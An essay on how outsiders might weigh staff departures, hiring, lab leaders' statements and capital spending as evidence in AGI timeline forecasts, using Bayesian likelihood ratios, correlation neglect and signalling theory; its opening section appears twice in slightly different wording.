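# Staff departures, hiring, public statements and spending as evidence in AI timeline forecasts

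## What do AI timeline forecasts rest on, and why look at what companies and their staff do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so people who have to plan around it use an AI timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. One person might think AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060, with the other 20% covering later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. When people quote a single year, they usually mean the median, the year by which they think arrival is 50% likely.

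Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An insider is a current or recent employee of one of them with access to unpublished information. Most people who publish timelines are not insiders and cannot see the labs' experiments. Some forecasters therefore try to estimate a date for AGI from what outsiders can see, such as who leaves, whom the labs want to hire, what their leaders say and how much money they commit. Observers have drawn conflicting conclusions from this kind of evidence. They took the August 2024 departures from OpenAI to mean that AGI was far off, and Google's leadership changes of August 2026 to mean that it was near.

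### What the forecasts are forecasts of

The definition of AGI above is close to the one in OpenAI's founding charter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses much the same definition and also lists alternatives. Some forecasters use "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. Others use "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

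Forecasts can also refer to different moments. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then appears in products, and later still shows up in productivity and employment. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

AI timeline forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor". A casual reader might take these to be the same thing, but the dates are 69 years apart, so a forecast quoted without its definition is nearly useless.

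### The usual inputs

The oldest method is to ask experts. They know the technology, and repeated surveys show how their forecasts change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. But no expert has a track record on AGI, since it hasn't happened yet. Sarma and colleagues also cite studies, based on rather little data, which found that past forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast.

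A newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, uses a much more precise question. Its panelists are AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on shorter-range questions, and they are surveyed regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the wave they answered in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

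Forecasting platforms let anyone enter a prediction and then combine the entries. A long-running example is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). These combined forecasts reflect news sooner than annual surveys do, and Metaculus has a good record on closed questions. However, every question needs criteria that somebody can check, and such criteria tend to set a lower bar. Metaculus' criteria for "weakly general" AI, a lesser milestone, included the maths section of a US college entrance exam and exploring all the rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

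Compute models base their forecasts on hardware. The most influential, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to project when AI developers would have matching resources. Its median was around 2050, but analysts who later used newer trend data in similar models got dates nearer 2030. An advantage of these models is their explicit structure. However, estimates of the brain's capacity vary by orders of magnitude, and the models rest on the assumption that a system with as much computation as a brain would be as capable as a person.

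The most-watched trend in what AI can do comes from METR, an evaluation group, which measures how long a human professional needs for the software tasks that an AI completes half the time. Wiblin (2026) said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded that July, that this length had doubled every seven months up to mid-2024 and every four months since. He also noted that the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, at tasks of roughly 12 to 24 hours, because METR had not been able to devise standard tasks that were hard enough.

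### A worked example

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo started after leaving OpenAI, builds on trends of this sort. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. In its update of 16 August 2026 the group preferred to forecast this from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The waiting time is then

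months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching the required uplift would therefore take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The group's full model has many more parts and gives similar results.

In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave estimates of "uplift today" that averaged 4. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the formula's other inputs stay the same, an uplift of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029. The forecast therefore shifts by more than a year and a half depending on a present-day figure that someone inside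 a lab could in principle measure but outsiders have to guess.

### Where the medians stand

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When made | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | August 2026 | November 2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system publicly announced, by the platform's criteria | September 2026 | February 2033 |
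| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

(The Kokotajlo and Metaculus figures are as readers quoted them in comments under the AI Futures Project update.)

Differences in definition explain some of this spread, but not most of it. Kokotajlo's milestone is, if anything, harder to reach, because it requires matching top experts at nearly everything rather than beating the 90th percentile. Yet his date falls more than twenty years before the expert panel's. The panel does require a product on sale at a tolerable price and agreement from most panelists that it qualifies, both of which take time. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically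 feasible, with no government slowing it. Those differences might account for a few years. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast the technology is moving.

The panel's headline year is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Someone who held exactly the median views would reach an even chance overall only in the year when the conditional probability hits 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). The expert medians put that probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that year falls somewhere in the later 2050s. The uncertainty is also wide on the early side, with a 25% chance by 2039.

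There is some evidence that the panel underestimates how fast AI will improve. The median expert predicted that the longest software task any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours long. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is one benchmark, in the field where AI is strongest, so I would not extrapolate from it to 2050.

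## What do AI timeline forecasts rest on, and why look at what companies and their staff do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so people who have to plan around it use an AI timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level. One person's timeline might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060, with the remaining 20% covering later dates and the chance that it never arrives. When people quote a single year, they usually mean the median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived.

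Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An insider is a current or recent employee of one of these labs who has access to unpublished information. Most people who publish timelines are not insiders, so they cannot see the labs' experiments. They can see who leaves, whom the labs want to hire, what lab leaders say and how much money the labs commit, and some forecasters try to use this evidence to estimate when AGI will arrive. Observers have drawn conflicting conclusions from it, taking the August 2024 departures from OpenAI to mean that AGI was far off and Google's leadership changes of August 2026 to mean that it was near.

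### What the forecasts are forecasts of

The definition of AGI above is close to the one in OpenAI's founding charter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses much the same definition and also lists alternatives. Some forecasters mean "high-level machine intelligence", machines that outperform humans at every task. Others mean "transformative AI", which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

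Forecasts can also refer to different moments. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then appears in products, and later still shows up in productivity and employment. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

Timeline forecasts depend so much on wording that one quoted without its definition is close to useless. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years between two things that a casual reader might take to be the same.

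### The usual inputs

The oldest method is to ask experts. They know the technology, and repeated surveys show how their views change. For example, the median forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But no expert has a track record on AGI, since it hasn't happened yet. Sarma and colleagues also cite studies of old predictions, based on rather little data, in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whatever year they were speaking.

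A newer survey uses a much more precise question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

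Forecasting platforms let anyone enter a prediction and then combine the entries. A long-running example is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). These crowds react to news faster than annual surveys do, and Metaculus has a good record on questions that have closed. But every question needs criteria somebody can check, and such criteria tend to be less demanding. The criteria for "weakly general" AI, a lesser milestone, included the maths section of a US college entrance exam and exploring all the rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

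Compute models base their forecasts on hardware. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, the most influential of them, used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to project when AI developers would have matching resources. Its median was around 2050, but analysts who later put newer trend data into similar models got dates nearer 2030. These models have the advantage of an explicit structure, but estimates of the brain's capacity vary by orders of magnitude, and the models assume that AI with as much computation as a brain would be as capable as a person.

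That leaves trends in what AI can do. The most-watched one comes from METR, an evaluation group that measures how long a human professional needs for the software tasks an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded that July, said this length had doubled every seven months up to mid-2024 and every four months since. He also said the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, at tasks of roughly 12 to 24 hours, because METR had been unable to devise standard tasks hard enough to test them further.

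### A worked example

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo started after leaving OpenAI, builds on trends of this sort. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. In its update of 16 August 2026 the group preferred to forecast this from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The waiting time is then

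months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That makes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The group's full model has many more parts and gives similar results.

Estimates of "uplift today" vary widely. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave answers with a geometric mean of 4. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the other inputs to the formula stay the same, a value of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and a value of 1.2 gives May 2029, more than a year and a half later. Somebody inside a lab could in principle measure the current uplift, but outsiders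 have to guess it.

### Where the medians stand

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When made | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | August 2026 | November 2028 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system publicly announced, by the platform's criteria | September 2026 | February 2033 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
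| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

(The first two figures are as readers quoted them in comments under the AI Futures Project update.)

Different definitions explain some of this spread, but not most of it. Kokotajlo's milestone is, if anything, harder to reach, since it requires matching top experts at nearly everything rather than beating the 90th percentile. Yet his date is more than twenty years before the expert panel's. The panel's definition does require a product on sale at a tolerable price, and most panelists must agree that it qualifies, both of which take time. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it. Those differences might account for some years of the gap, and the rest is disagreement about how fast the technology is moving.

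The panel's headline year is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Given that condition, the expert medians put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held exactly the median views would reach an even chance overall when the conditional probability was 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), somewhere in the later 2050s. The medians also allow for a much earlier arrival, with a 25% conditional chance by 2039.

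The panel's forecasts may be too slow. Its median expert expected the longest software task an AI could complete with 80% reliability to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. This is one benchmark, in the field where AI is strongest, and it is weak evidence about 2050.

These medians move in both directions. The Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to April 2030 in early 2025, then rose to June 2033 by late October of that year, as a related question page by the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) showed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because of three months of fast progress in coding. Direct evidence from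 one busy quarter can therefore shift a forecast by about a year and a half. Any claim about how far a resignation or a job advertisement should shift a forecast has to be judged against that figure.

### Why outsiders turn to indirect signs

Some of the worst gaps in the direct evidence concern things only the labs can see. For example, labs train models heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding, but Wiblin says nobody outside the labs knows how much this improves performance on messier work, such as running a business. He counts this among the four biggest open questions about AGI, and says the labs may know more from their own experiments but are not publishing it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that forecasters no longer had strong quantitative indicators against transformative AI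 coming soon, and "are flying blind".

The leaders of AI labs, who have the closest view of the technology, keep giving much earlier dates than everyone else. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts "fall far short" of the lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may know something others don't, they may be selling something, or they may simply spend their days among people who agree with them. Their statements fit all three explanations, so it is natural to compare them with what companies and their staff do. Much of this is visible, since staff announce that they are leaving, companies advertise jobs publicly, and large contracts appear in company filings.

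The signs fall into four families:

- Departures. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which, as 80,000 Hours recounts, meant risking millions of dollars in equity.
- Hiring. A lab advertises for go-to-market roles, that is, jobs in selling a product or helping customers adopt it.
- Statements. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027.
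- Resource commitments. The AI sector was on course for perhaps $600 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) in 2026, by Wiblin's estimate.

### How much forecasters use them

On the whole, AI timeline forecasts rest little, and very unevenly, on what companies and their staff do. Wiblin's review is a fair sample of what a careful outsider looks at. He considers seven pieces of evidence from the first half of 2026: the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, METR's task lengths, the jump in capability that came with Mythos, Anthropic's figures on how much Claude speeds up the company's research, AI's poor performance at running shops and cafés, an OpenAI model's disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry, and the cost of letting models think for longer. Together they shortened his timeline by about a year. The list includes no departures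 or hiring. He discusses capital expenditure under revenue, where he asks whether sales can pay it back. He mentions insiders' fears only at the end, as a reason to slow AI development, and does not count them among the seven.

However, one of the seven relies on a company's own claims. The figures on Claude's contribution to research come from Anthropic, and some are from a survey of staff impressions, which Wiblin discounts because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The AI Futures Project also relies on Anthropic's surveys for its uplift estimates and discounts them similarly. It extrapolates from revenue too, although a reader objected that a lab can sell more without getting much closer to AI that works without human coders.

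Sarma and colleagues treat investment by the big technology firms as an implicit forecast, but warn that fear of falling behind a rival could lead firms to spend just as much. Forecasters on Metaculus seem less interested in spending. In October 2025, Anthony's page there listed multi-year computing contracts, confirmed through filings, as a factor in the forecast, but nobody had voted on how strong a factor they were.

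Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI is automating AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They want the labs to measure it internally, in formats they could share, but concede that labs may be reluctant for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. They think it would be "far less reliable" for outsiders to infer the level of automation from indirect signals. That comparison is surely right, but it is a judgement in a literature review, not backed by any test, and it concerns one specific quantity. Indirect signals may still be useful when outsiders can't see the labs' own measurements, though it is hard to know how unreliable those signals are.

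The AI Futures Project offered one argument for why such a sign should count as evidence. In April 2026 its forecasters gave a little weight to the views of some lab researchers they respect, who kept predicting, in public and in private, that automated AI research would arrive sooner than the group itself thought. They argued that if nobody at the AI companies believed an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. The fact that some researchers do believe it must therefore be at least some evidence in favour, even though many of their colleagues expect it later. The forecasters did not give a figure for that weight.

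## How far should one event move a forecast?

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, makes it possible to put a number on the weight that lab researchers' views, or any other sign, should have in a forecast. The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). The rule is then

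odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982) used it to measure the strength of evidence in court. A ratio above 1 favours guilt, a ratio below 1 favours innocence, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence has no value because it was equally likely either way.

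### One departure

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, and then a senior researcher leaves a frontier lab. If AGI is that near, a senior researcher leaves in 60% of months, and if it is not, in 50%. These percentages are made up, and a real estimate would start from the labs' attrition rates. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.30, and the probability rises to 0.30 ÷ 1.30, or about 23%.

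The forecast rises by only three points because the departure was nearly as likely if AGI was far off, which is easy to miss when thinking only about the 60%. For comparison, *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a patient whose odds of being sick are also 1 to 4. The patient tests positive, but the test is mediocre, flagging 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones. Even so, its likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability that the patient is sick from 20% to 43%.

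A ratio of 1.2 moves a distant median more than a near one. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, a 20% chance within three years means a median 9.3 years away, and the departure brings it about six months closer. The same ratio brings a median two years away only about two months closer. Three months of progress in coding moved the AI Futures Project's medians by a year and a half when they were already short, so that progress was far stronger evidence than a departure of this kind.

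This result depends on the two percentages. Someone who thinks senior staff would stay to see AGI through might put them at 50% and 60% instead, and the same departure would then lower the forecast to 17%. People who disagree about whether a resignation should raise or lower the forecast disagree about which percentage is higher. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) criticised the idea that other people should adopt a forensic expert's ratio as their own. Forecasters have even less to base a ratio on than forensic laboratories do, so they should publish the two percentages along with the ratio and let readers substitute their own.

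People also tend to read too much into weak evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks with different mixes of suits, and asked how likely it was that the card came from each deck. The researchers measured the strength of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Participants treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong, switching from overestimating to underestimating at a ratio of about 1.8. On the researchers' fitted curve, people would treat a ratio of 1.2 as 1.27, which adds only one percentage point to the forecast here, but the error recurs with every new piece of weak evidence.

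Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in options on the S&P 500. Prices moved too much when the options had months left, and too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks. AGI timelines look more like the long-dated options. However, the theory predicts this pattern when people know which way the evidence points, and with departures they often don't. When they are unsure, it generally predicts that they will react too little.

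### From the act to the belief, and from the belief to the fact

Any information a departure carries about timelines comes from what the person who left believed about them. The forecaster therefore has to infer the belief from the departure, and then the likely timeline from the belief. Schum and Martin call this "cascaded" inference. In their example, a witness of doubtful credibility testifies that the defendant was at the scene of the crime. The jury has to judge whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there suggests guilt.

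Take an act more striking than an ordinary resignation, such as giving up a large sum of money to leave. Suppose its probability is 50% if insiders believe that AGI is near and 10% if they don't, so it is five times likelier from believers. But insiders can be wrong. Suppose they believe AGI is near in 80% of the worlds where it is near and in 50% of the worlds where it is not. (Only a record of insiders' past forecasts could supply real figures.) If AGI's actual nearness affects the act only through what insiders believe, the probability of the act is

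if AGI is near: (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.42

if AGI is not near: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30

The likelihood ratio for AGI itself is 0.42 ÷ 0.30 = 1.4, which raises the forecast from 20% to 26%. A forecaster who skipped the second step and used the ratio of 5 would get 56%.

A more revealing act would raise the forecast only slightly more. Even if only insiders who believed AGI was near did it, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and the forecast could not exceed 29%. Better-informed insiders would make more difference. If they wrongly believed AGI was near in only 20% of the worlds where it is far off, instead of 50%, the original act would have a ratio of 2.3 and would raise the forecast to 37%.

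The same numbers apply to the AI Futures Project's argument that some lab researchers' belief in early automation must be some evidence for it, because a complete absence of such belief would be evidence against it. Learning for certain that insiders do *not* believe AGI is near has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which cuts the forecast from 20% to 9%. Learning for certain that they do believe it raises the forecast only to 29%. So the argument is valid, but when insiders are prone to false alarms, their belief is weaker evidence than their disbelief.

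Outsiders often learn about the act from a news report or an anonymous source, so they also have to judge whether the person really left, and whether it was for the reason given. Each uncertain step brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

### Counting one quarrel three times

Suppose a senior researcher leaves in each of three successive months, and each departure has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the departures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, the forecaster can multiply the ratios (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73), and the forecast rises from 20% to 30%. If instead all three left over the same quarrel with the chief executive, and the second and third would have followed the first whether or not AGI was near, those two departures have a ratio of 1. The first departure raises the forecast to 23%, and it should stay there.

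Real cases usually fall in between. A colleague's exit may make someone more likely, but not certain, to leave, and the later departure then has a ratio between 1 and 1.2.

Schum and Martin distinguish this situation, where one event makes the next highly probable anyway, from one where several witnesses describe the same event, as when five newspapers report one resignation. In their experiments, people who had to weigh a large amount of evidence in their heads overvalued redundant testimony and sometimes treated contradictory testimony as corroboration. They did not make these errors when asked about each logical step separately.

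In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested how people handle reports that share a source. Participants had to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. In one round the true number was 250, and four computers produced independent estimates of 179, 295, 288 and 277. One group saw these estimates, which average about 260. The other group saw 179 and its average with each of the other three estimates (237, 234 and 228). This group knew how the averages were calculated, so they could have worked out the original estimates and reached 260 too. Simply averaging the four numbers they saw gives 219, because the low first estimate is counted several times.

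Across ten such rounds, the second group's answers depended too heavily on the shared source. Most people corrected for it either fully or hardly at all. The problem almost disappeared when participants had only two messages, and the vast majority answered correctly after working with both versions of the task. People can apparently make the correction once they notice it is needed. Outsiders reading about a lab have a harder task than these participants, who knew exactly which source the messages shared.

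### What the news leaves out

News about the labs has a strong selection effect, meaning that the cases people see are not typical of all cases. Researchers who resign with a public warning make headlines, while those who keep working do not. With enough staff, there will almost always be a resignation like this to report.

Suppose a lab has 200 senior staff, and each has a 2% chance per year of leaving with a dramatic warning if AGI is near and a 1% chance if it is not. If one person whom the forecaster picked in advance leaves this way, the likelihood ratio is 2. But if staff decide independently, the chance that at least one of the 200 does so in a year is 98% if AGI is near and 87% if it is not. For a forecaster who learns only that "a senior researcher has left with a warning", the ratio is therefore 1.13, which raises the probability that AGI is near from 20% to 22%. The number of such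 exits would be more informative, because the expected number is four a year if AGI is near and two if it is not.

Months when nobody leaves are evidence too. In the original example, a month without a senior departure has a probability of 40% if AGI is near and 50% if it is not, so its ratio is 0.8 and it lowers the forecast from 20% to 17%. If a year has departures in seven months and none in the other five, and the months are independent, a forecaster who updates only on the departures multiplies seven ratios of 1.2, gets 3.6, and ends the year at 47%. A forecaster who also counts the quiet months gets 1.17 and ends at 23%. If only six months had departures, the whole year would be evidence against AGI being near, and the forecast would fall to 16%.

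### When an event and its opposite both count in favour

A forecaster can't count both departures and low turnover as evidence that AGI is near, even though each interpretation is plausible on its own. Staff might leave because they have seen something alarming, or stay because they don't want to miss the big moment. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why the same person can't use both arguments, with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took it as proof of guilt whether the accused had led a bad life or a good one, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous.

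The mathematical reason is that the forecast before the evidence must equal the average of the possible forecasts after it, weighted by how likely each is. In the running example, the forecaster expects a departure with probability (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 52%. So

(52% × 23.1%) + (48% × 16.7%) = 20%

If an event and its exact opposite would both raise a 20% forecast, the average of the two resulting forecasts would be above 20%, and the forecaster should have started higher. Departures among safety researchers and low turnover among engineers are not exact opposites, so both could suggest that AGI is near, but then some other combination of safety departures and engineer turnover has to suggest that it is far off.

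The mistake is hard to spot in any single case because the public hears how someone interprets what happened, but not how they would have interpreted the opposite. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason scientists write down their predictions in advance. A forecaster could do the same by recording, before the next resignation, which kinds of departure would raise the forecast and which would lower it. Someone who took the OpenAI departures of 2024 as a sign that AGI was far off, and Google's changes of 2026 as a sign that it was near, may have had good reasons for treating them differently, but those reasons deserve less trust if they were thought up afterwards.

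### Costly signals and cheap talk

Some acts and statements reveal much more about a person's beliefs than others. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), a survey of the economic theory, compares a doctor's framed degree, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic and a phone message from an old friend. Doctors face heavy penalties for faking credentials, so the degree is probably real. The manufacturer probably paid the celebrity, who may not use the product. The message takes almost no effort to leave, and nothing forces it to be true.

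A costly signal is an act expensive enough that someone without the belief it expresses would be unlikely to do it. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which employers can see an applicant's education but not their ability. Less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 in effort and money, but a more able worker only 0.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a less able worker who got that education would keep 0.5 after its cost, which is less than the lower wage of 1. A more able worker would keep 1.25. Only the more able workers therefore get the education, so it reveals their ability.

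The employer can learn something from a worker's education because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everybody 0.75, both groups would get it and the likelihood ratio would be 1, so the employer would learn nothing even though everyone had paid for the signal.

When a researcher gives up valuable shares to leave a lab, the forecaster has to ask whether the shares are easier to give up for someone who believes AGI is near. A believer may expect the shares to be worth a fortune. Believers would then lose more money by leaving, so the departure suggests disbelief. But a believer who also thinks that AGI will be dangerous may care little about the shares. Much of the disagreement about departures comes from forecasters having different kinds of believers in mind.

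A costly signal can also be strong evidence of one thing and weak evidence of another. Spence noted that education might reveal ability for some jobs but not others. Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement, which is strong evidence that he wanted to be free to criticise the company. It is weaker evidence about when he expected AGI, since someone with a long timeline might also want that freedom.

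Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make at little expense or risk, whether or not it is true. It can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Rabin imagine a company that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that didn't suit her ability, she has no reason to lie about that ability, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, the company learns nothing from what she says about her ability.

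Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) covers the cases in between, where the speaker wants to exaggerate only up to a point. It shows that the speaker will then reveal only a rough range, and that communication can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose a lab's chief executive has a private estimate of the chance of AGI within three years, and investors think any figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The executive wants them to believe a figure 10 points higher than the private one. Exact numbers won't work, because investors would subtract 10 points and the executive would respond by adding 20. But the executive can credibly say "unlikely" for anything below 30% and "likely" for anything above. Investors will then guess the middle of the range, which is 15% for "unlikely" and 65% for "likely". An executive whose private figure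 is 20% wants investors to believe 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, and so has no reason to lie.

"Likely" in this example covers everything from 30% to 100%, so investors learn only a little. If the executive wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no dividing line would work and investors would learn nothing.

Farrell and Rabin remark that people do not seem to lie as much as game theory suggests they should. They also say that listeners usually interpret cheap talk by starting from the ordinary meaning of the words and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?"

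*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold facts but cannot fake them. A signed contract in a company filing comes close to this second case. A forecaster can usually trust that the contract exists, but should ask what the company left out.

### Questions to ask about any signal

A forecaster who has no figures to put into these formulas can still get a rough idea of a signal's strength from four questions.

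- How common is it? The base rate, which is how often something happens in a comparable group, limits how much it can mean. If senior people leave in half of all months when AGI is far off, the ratio for a departure cannot exceed 2, because the probability of a departure when AGI is near cannot exceed 100%. Even then the forecast would rise only from 20% to 33%.
- What else causes it? Suppose that, if AGI is near, alarm about it would cause a departure in 10% of months. If burnout, rival offers and quarrels already cause one in 50% of months, the ratio is only 1.1. If they cause one in just 5% of months, it is 2.9.
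- Who pays if it misleads? A chief executive whose optimistic forecast turns out wrong may have raised billions on it in the meantime. A researcher who turned down money because of a mistaken belief has personally lost it.
- What would its absence have meant? If the forecaster would have shrugged at a year without resignations, a year with them should not matter much either. Spence pointed out that employers can hold false beliefs indefinitely about people who never apply to them, because no data arrive to correct the error. A forecaster who keeps track only of the people who leave has the same problem.

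## How much do people inside AI companies know that the public does not?

Outsiders can learn something new about AGI from what lab staff do and say only if the staff know things that outsiders don't. If the staff know little more than a well-read outsider, their beliefs are mostly opinions about public facts, and a forecaster can weigh those facts directly.

### The crystal-ball estimate

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated insiders' advantage in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026). He compared a job at a frontier lab, with the private information employees normally get, to a crystal ball that would show him everything he was going to know about AI *n* months later. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful for learning about AI if *n* were 2.5.

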